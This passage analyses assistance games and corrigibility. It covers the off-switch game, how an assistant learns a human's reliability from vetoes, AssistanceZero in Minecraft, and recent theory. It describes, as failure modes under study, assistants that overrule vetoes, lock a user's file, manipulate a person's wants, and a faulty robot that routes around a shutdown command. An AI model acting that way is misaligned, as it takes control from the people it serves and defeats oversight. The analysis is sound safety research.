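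People's words and actions may then differ without either being wrong. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what sounds acceptable, while choices reflect the circumstances and trade-offs of the moment. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes richer models of value that could distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences. That would help an assistant give Thursday's craving for a party less weight than a wish the student has held all year. But someone has to decide that lasting wishes deserve more weight, and a student who thinks they have always been too cautious might disagree.

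In ordinary life, people's statements, choices and regrets agree often enough that it may not matter much which one we follow. Armstrong warns in *Why we need a theory of human values* that they could conflict in extreme situations, and that asking which to follow would then make little sense because they would no longer be tracking the same thing. A powerful AI could create such situations. Still, many questions have clear answers even without a single true reward function. The student may want different things on Monday and Thursday and regret both on Friday, but the student never wants the assistant to delete the essay.

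## An assistant that learns its human model while it helps

An assistant often has to act before it knows exactly what someone wants. Letting the person stop it can limit the damage from its mistakes, but only if the person stops the right actions. Whether the assistant has a reason to let the person stop it therefore depends on its model of how the person makes decisions, which it may still be learning.

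### Why uncertainty leads to deference

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action without knowing its value to a person, U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

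Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign.

This reasoning fails if the person's choice has nothing to do with U. A robot gains nothing by leaving itself open to being switched off by lightning. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

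Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the person's approval rises with the value of the action, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting if approval rises with value. If approval falls as value rises, the robot should never wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It's clear what the car should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

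### A veto with two explanations

Suppose an assistant makes proposals that are each worth +1 to a person with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. The person vetoes bad proposals with probability q and good ones with probability 1 − q. At q = 1 the person is rational, and at q = 0 the person is reversed, like the student in the negated decomposition. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Deferring is worth

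0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3,

because good proposals go ahead with probability q and bad ones with probability 1 − q. The assistant therefore defers only if q exceeds 0.7. If the share of good proposals is g instead of 0.7, the same calculation gives a threshold of g. An assistant whose proposals are 99 percent good will defer only to someone who judges them correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

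The assistant could also ask and then do the opposite of what the person says. This is worth 0.7 − q, which is better than acting without asking if q is below 0.3.

An assistant that learns its human model has to estimate q from the vetoes. At g = 0.7, the person vetoes a proposal with probability

0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q.

Someone with q = 0.9 vetoes 34 percent of proposals, and someone with q = 0.1 vetoes 66 percent. If the assistant starts with even odds on these two values and sees seven vetoes in 20 proposals, q = 0.9 becomes more than 50 times as likely as q = 0.1.

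If good and bad proposals are equally likely, the probability of a veto is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is one half whatever q is, so no number of vetoes can change the assistant's beliefs about q. A rational person who dislikes a proposal and a reversed person who likes it both veto it, and the assistant has no reason to expect one case more than the other.

At g = 0.7, the assistant can identify the planner only because its prior over rewards assumes that 70 percent of its proposals are good, which is an assumption about what the person wants. Suppose only 30 percent are good and the person has q = 0.9. The person then vetoes 66 percent of proposals, which is what the assistant expects from someone with q = 0.1. The assistant concludes that the person is reversed, so it starts carrying out the proposals the person vetoes and dropping the ones the person approves. It loses an average of 0.6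 per proposal, whereas deferring would have gained 0.2, and further vetoes make it more confident that the person is reversed.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) criticises an earlier analysis by Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option. Benavoli and colleagues call this unrealistic, and for people it surely is. But an assistant that learned its human model only by predicting vetoes would have no reason to make the assumption about the planner that rules it out.

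### When the assistant's own model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer to a person. In Carey's game, one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function. A faulty robot rates a risky action highly whatever the person wants, so no instruction can change what it does. In half of the games with a faulty robot, the person loses 50 from the action. This happens in 5 percent of all games, so the average loss is 2.5 per game, while the most that anyone can gain from a game is 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot treats the command as evidence about what the person wants, and its reward function favours the action whatever that is.

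Other guarantees depend on how the person behaves. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game follows shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers what a person wants from the person's orders. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it obeys less and less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. This is an advantage if the robot's model is right. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant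 features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) and tests whether a reward function inferred from each order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If it often would not, the robot's model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot should keep obeying. This check improved the results when features were missing, but it detects only orders that no reward function in the robot's model can explain. An optimist's order to keep revising would pass, because a perfectionist's reward function would explain it.

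### A building assistant in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier ones had fewer than 20. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. The assistant can do some tasks while knowing little about the blueprint, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but it must know the blueprint in detail to add the final decorations.

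AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves in chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. An assistant can't search this way directly, because it isn't given the person's next action or the value of each block. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and searches using those predictions. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing in the same game, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its reward.

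The assistant also needed simulated people to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. They compared eight human models. Some chose actions only to maximise the reward, some imitated the recordings, and some combined imitation with a search for actions that complete the blueprint. The table shows four of these models. Its middle column gives each model's error in predicting people who built alone, so lower is better.

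| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house built alone in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues reward, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% |
| Pursues reward by searching ahead | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitates people and searches ahead | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The models that only pursued reward built far too fast and predicted people badly. Assistants trained with them did worst. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The researchers chose the model that combined imitation with search, froze it, and trained the assistant to help it.

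Without help, this simulated person took 245 building actions per house. With AssistanceZero, the person took 179, and the assistant built about 26 percent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate human helpers saved only about four actions.

Sixteen real participants then each built a house that the assistant had never seen. After a practice round, they built it alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the participant removed a block or two, it removed the rest.

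The assistant could tell goals from errors because the researchers knew the goals. When a recorded person placed a block that didn't match the blueprint, the human model could learn that people sometimes make this mistake, rather than that this person wanted the block there. The blueprints also served as the correct answers for training the assistant to guess goals. Like the gridworld algorithm with known rewards, this method assumes that people pursue their own goals much as they pursue assigned ones.

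The user study shares this assumption. It measured success against the assigned blueprint, so the assistant earned its reward for building a pointed roof even if the participant would have preferred a flat one. This is a reasonable way to test whether an assistant can infer a hidden goal among 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which was the purpose of the study, but it doesn't show whether the assistant could distinguish the optimist from the perfectionist.

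Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar way, by prompting a language model to act as a person with a given task, so the task would again be known. But Liu, Geng and colleagues found that language models overestimate how rational people are, and an assistant trained with such a model might learn the same error.

### Counting a changed person as satisfied

An assistant can also change the behaviour it learns from. While trying to improve the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building.

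Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same danger can arise when the assistant's goal is to satisfy the person. A person's policy includes what they would do after manipulation, drugs or brain surgery. Suppose an assistant can either leave a rational person alone or change them so that they competently pursue a different reward function. In one decomposition, the person is rational throughout and wants something new after the change. In another, the person still wants what they always wanted, but the assistant has taken control of their behaviour. Both decompositions fit everything the person does before and after the change.

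An assistant that is nearly sure of the second decomposition may still make the change. Say that it scores outcomes from 0 to 100, and that a person left alone will reach 60 by their own standards. The assistant could instead make them want something very easy to get, such as looking at a blue wall, and organise their life so that they reach 100 by the new standard and 59.8 by the old one. If the assistant gives a probability of just 1 percent to the view that the new want is genuine, the change is worth

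0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 = 60.2,

which is slightly more than 60. The assistant can choose which new want to create, so it can search for one that is easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the old ones. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a very low probability.

If the person isn't fully rational, the assistant can gain by changing them into someone who pursues their original wants perfectly, even without the improbable decomposition. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that robots shouldn't always obey irrational people, because a robot that best served such a person's preferences would take control away from them.

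In the late essay example, this can require little confidence. At an ordinary penalty and a 90 percent risk of lateness, another evening of revision is worth 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 to the perfectionist and 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4 to the optimist. An assistant that maximises expected value and can lock the essay file will lock it if it assigns a probability above 21 percent to the student being an optimist. It may therefore take control from a student who it believes is probably a perfectionist, and nothing the student does in any course will change that probability.

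Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's reward function as putting them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. Under this definition, the blue wall counts as overriding if the person would otherwise have done much better by their original wants, but an assistant can apply the definition only once it has the right decomposition. The definition also has no neutral starting point, so an assistant that fails to make someone perfectly rational has overridden them too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination, which are probably what most people would object to losing.

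### What recent theory assumes about the human

Theorists have continued to prove results about assistance games, and the results depend on different assumptions about the person.

Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that learns someone's preferences from a set of past choices and then recommends an action. If the person is rational, the robot always leaves the final decision to them. If the person sometimes chooses wrongly between options of similar value, the robot leaves the decision to them only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about their preferences, rather than relying on a single best estimate. The model treats these mistakes as random noise and assumes that the robot and the person both know how much noise there is. Benavoli and colleagues also point out that a person who has to choose between two options they can't compare may answer differently on different days, and so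 seem irrational without having made a mistake.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot can become impossible to correct even when the person makes no mistakes. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the person simply works towards the shape, and gives A an initial probability b, then a block at the side raises this to

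2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.25, the result is 0.4. The robot still expects B and completes it, and no move by the person can prevent this.

Their solution is a robot that assumes the person is trying to teach it. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot now infers from a block at the side that the person wants A. They argue that this makes a robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right, but a responsive robot can still respond in the wrong direction. The method also requires both players to know the robot's initial beliefs, and it starts from a Boltzmann model of how people act.

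*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to removing the human model. The person and the assistant play many rounds, and the person's preferences can change between rounds. The assistant learns which responses to each human action earn a high reward, without modelling why the person acted. In the long run, the two together earn at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

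This guarantee holds even when the planner is unknown because the assistant sees the reward after every round. In the veto example, an assistant that saw +1 or −1 after each proposal it carried out could learn how reliable the person was, even if good and bad proposals were equally likely. The guarantee also requires that the person follow a particular learning algorithm and that the preferences be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to assist well has fundamental limits if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant could change what people want.

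None of these guarantees covers an assistant that has to learn both the reward and the planner from behaviour alone.

### Acting without a settled answer

One response is to keep several decompositions and choose actions that do reasonably well under all of them. This works well when the remaining candidates largely agree. Neither the optimist nor the perfectionist, for instance, wants the assistant to delete the essay. When they disagree, the assistant needs a common scale to weigh one candidate's gains against another's losses. Someone has to choose that scale, since the students' behaviour doesn't reveal it. Dividing all of the optimist's values by ten, for example, would reduce the harm of another evening from 4.4 to 0.44, and the assistant would lock the file only if it gave the optimist a probability above 73 percent.

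Caution can also mean intervening. On the original scale, the human can lose at most 1.2 if the assistant locks the file and up to 4.4 if it leaves the file unlocked, so an assistant that guards against the worst case locks it. If the negated decomposition is also possible, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum.

Extra uncertainty also makes an assistant less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty to encourage deference reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes the need for a balance, because a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. An agent that keeps learning also has trouble keeping the alternatives in its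 model, because training for prediction gives it no reason to represent both students.

Asking questions can reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the person, but the assistant gives up some value while it learns. Suppose the assistant in the veto example is equally unsure whether q is 0.9 or 0.1. Obeying the person's vetoes is then worth 0.2 per proposal on average, compared with 0.4 for acting alone, so the assistant loses about 4 over a trial of 20 proposals. If the trial reveals which value of q is correct, the assistant can gain 0.6 per proposal by following the person when q is 0.9 or doing the opposite when q is 0.1, and it makes up the loss over the next 20 proposals. But the assistant learns nothing about q from the trial if good and bad proposals are equally likely, and it draws the wrong conclusion if it has overestimated how good its proposals are.

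An assistant can usually learn more from the answer to a question than from a veto. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that chat assistants trained in assistance games would learn to ask for clarification, because their reward would depend on the outcome of the whole conversation. The assistant still has to assume something about how people's answers relate to what they want, and its questions can shape the preferences it asks about. An assistant that keeps learning would also have to repeat its trials, since people who have approved a hundred sensible proposals may stop reading them carefully.

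Freezing the human model, as in the Minecraft experiment, prevents the assistant from deciding halfway through that the person is reversed. It also causes mistakes, though these can be small in the veto example. If the assistant has fixed q at 0.9 and the person's true reliability falls to 0.6, deferring earns 0.3 when acting alone would have earned 0.4. The harm is greater for an agent whose abilities keep growing, because it will meet people in situations unlike any in the original data. A human model built from 18 sessions of house-building is little help in predicting how people behave when an assistant offers to manage their savings. In a brain-like agent, a frozen human model would also have the same problem as frozen emotional reactions, because the world-model around it keeps changing.

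An assistant can also help without inferring rewards, by imitating good human helpers. The imitation-trained Minecraft assistant was barely useful, but it learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant, so the result is weak evidence about how well imitation would work with more data. An imitator relies on the helpers it copies to judge what the person wants. This is a problem for an agent that keeps learning, because it will eventually be able to do things that no human helper has done and will have no examples of them to imitate.

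Programmers could also make deference independent of the human model. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of task success could outweigh them. They note that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data, which suggests that programmers would have to build it in. Carey tried a simpler version, in which the robot always shuts down on command. This made the game with the sign error worth playing again, because the person could stop a faulty robot before it did harm. But when Carey added a route that avoided the only place where the command worked, the faulty robot took that route.
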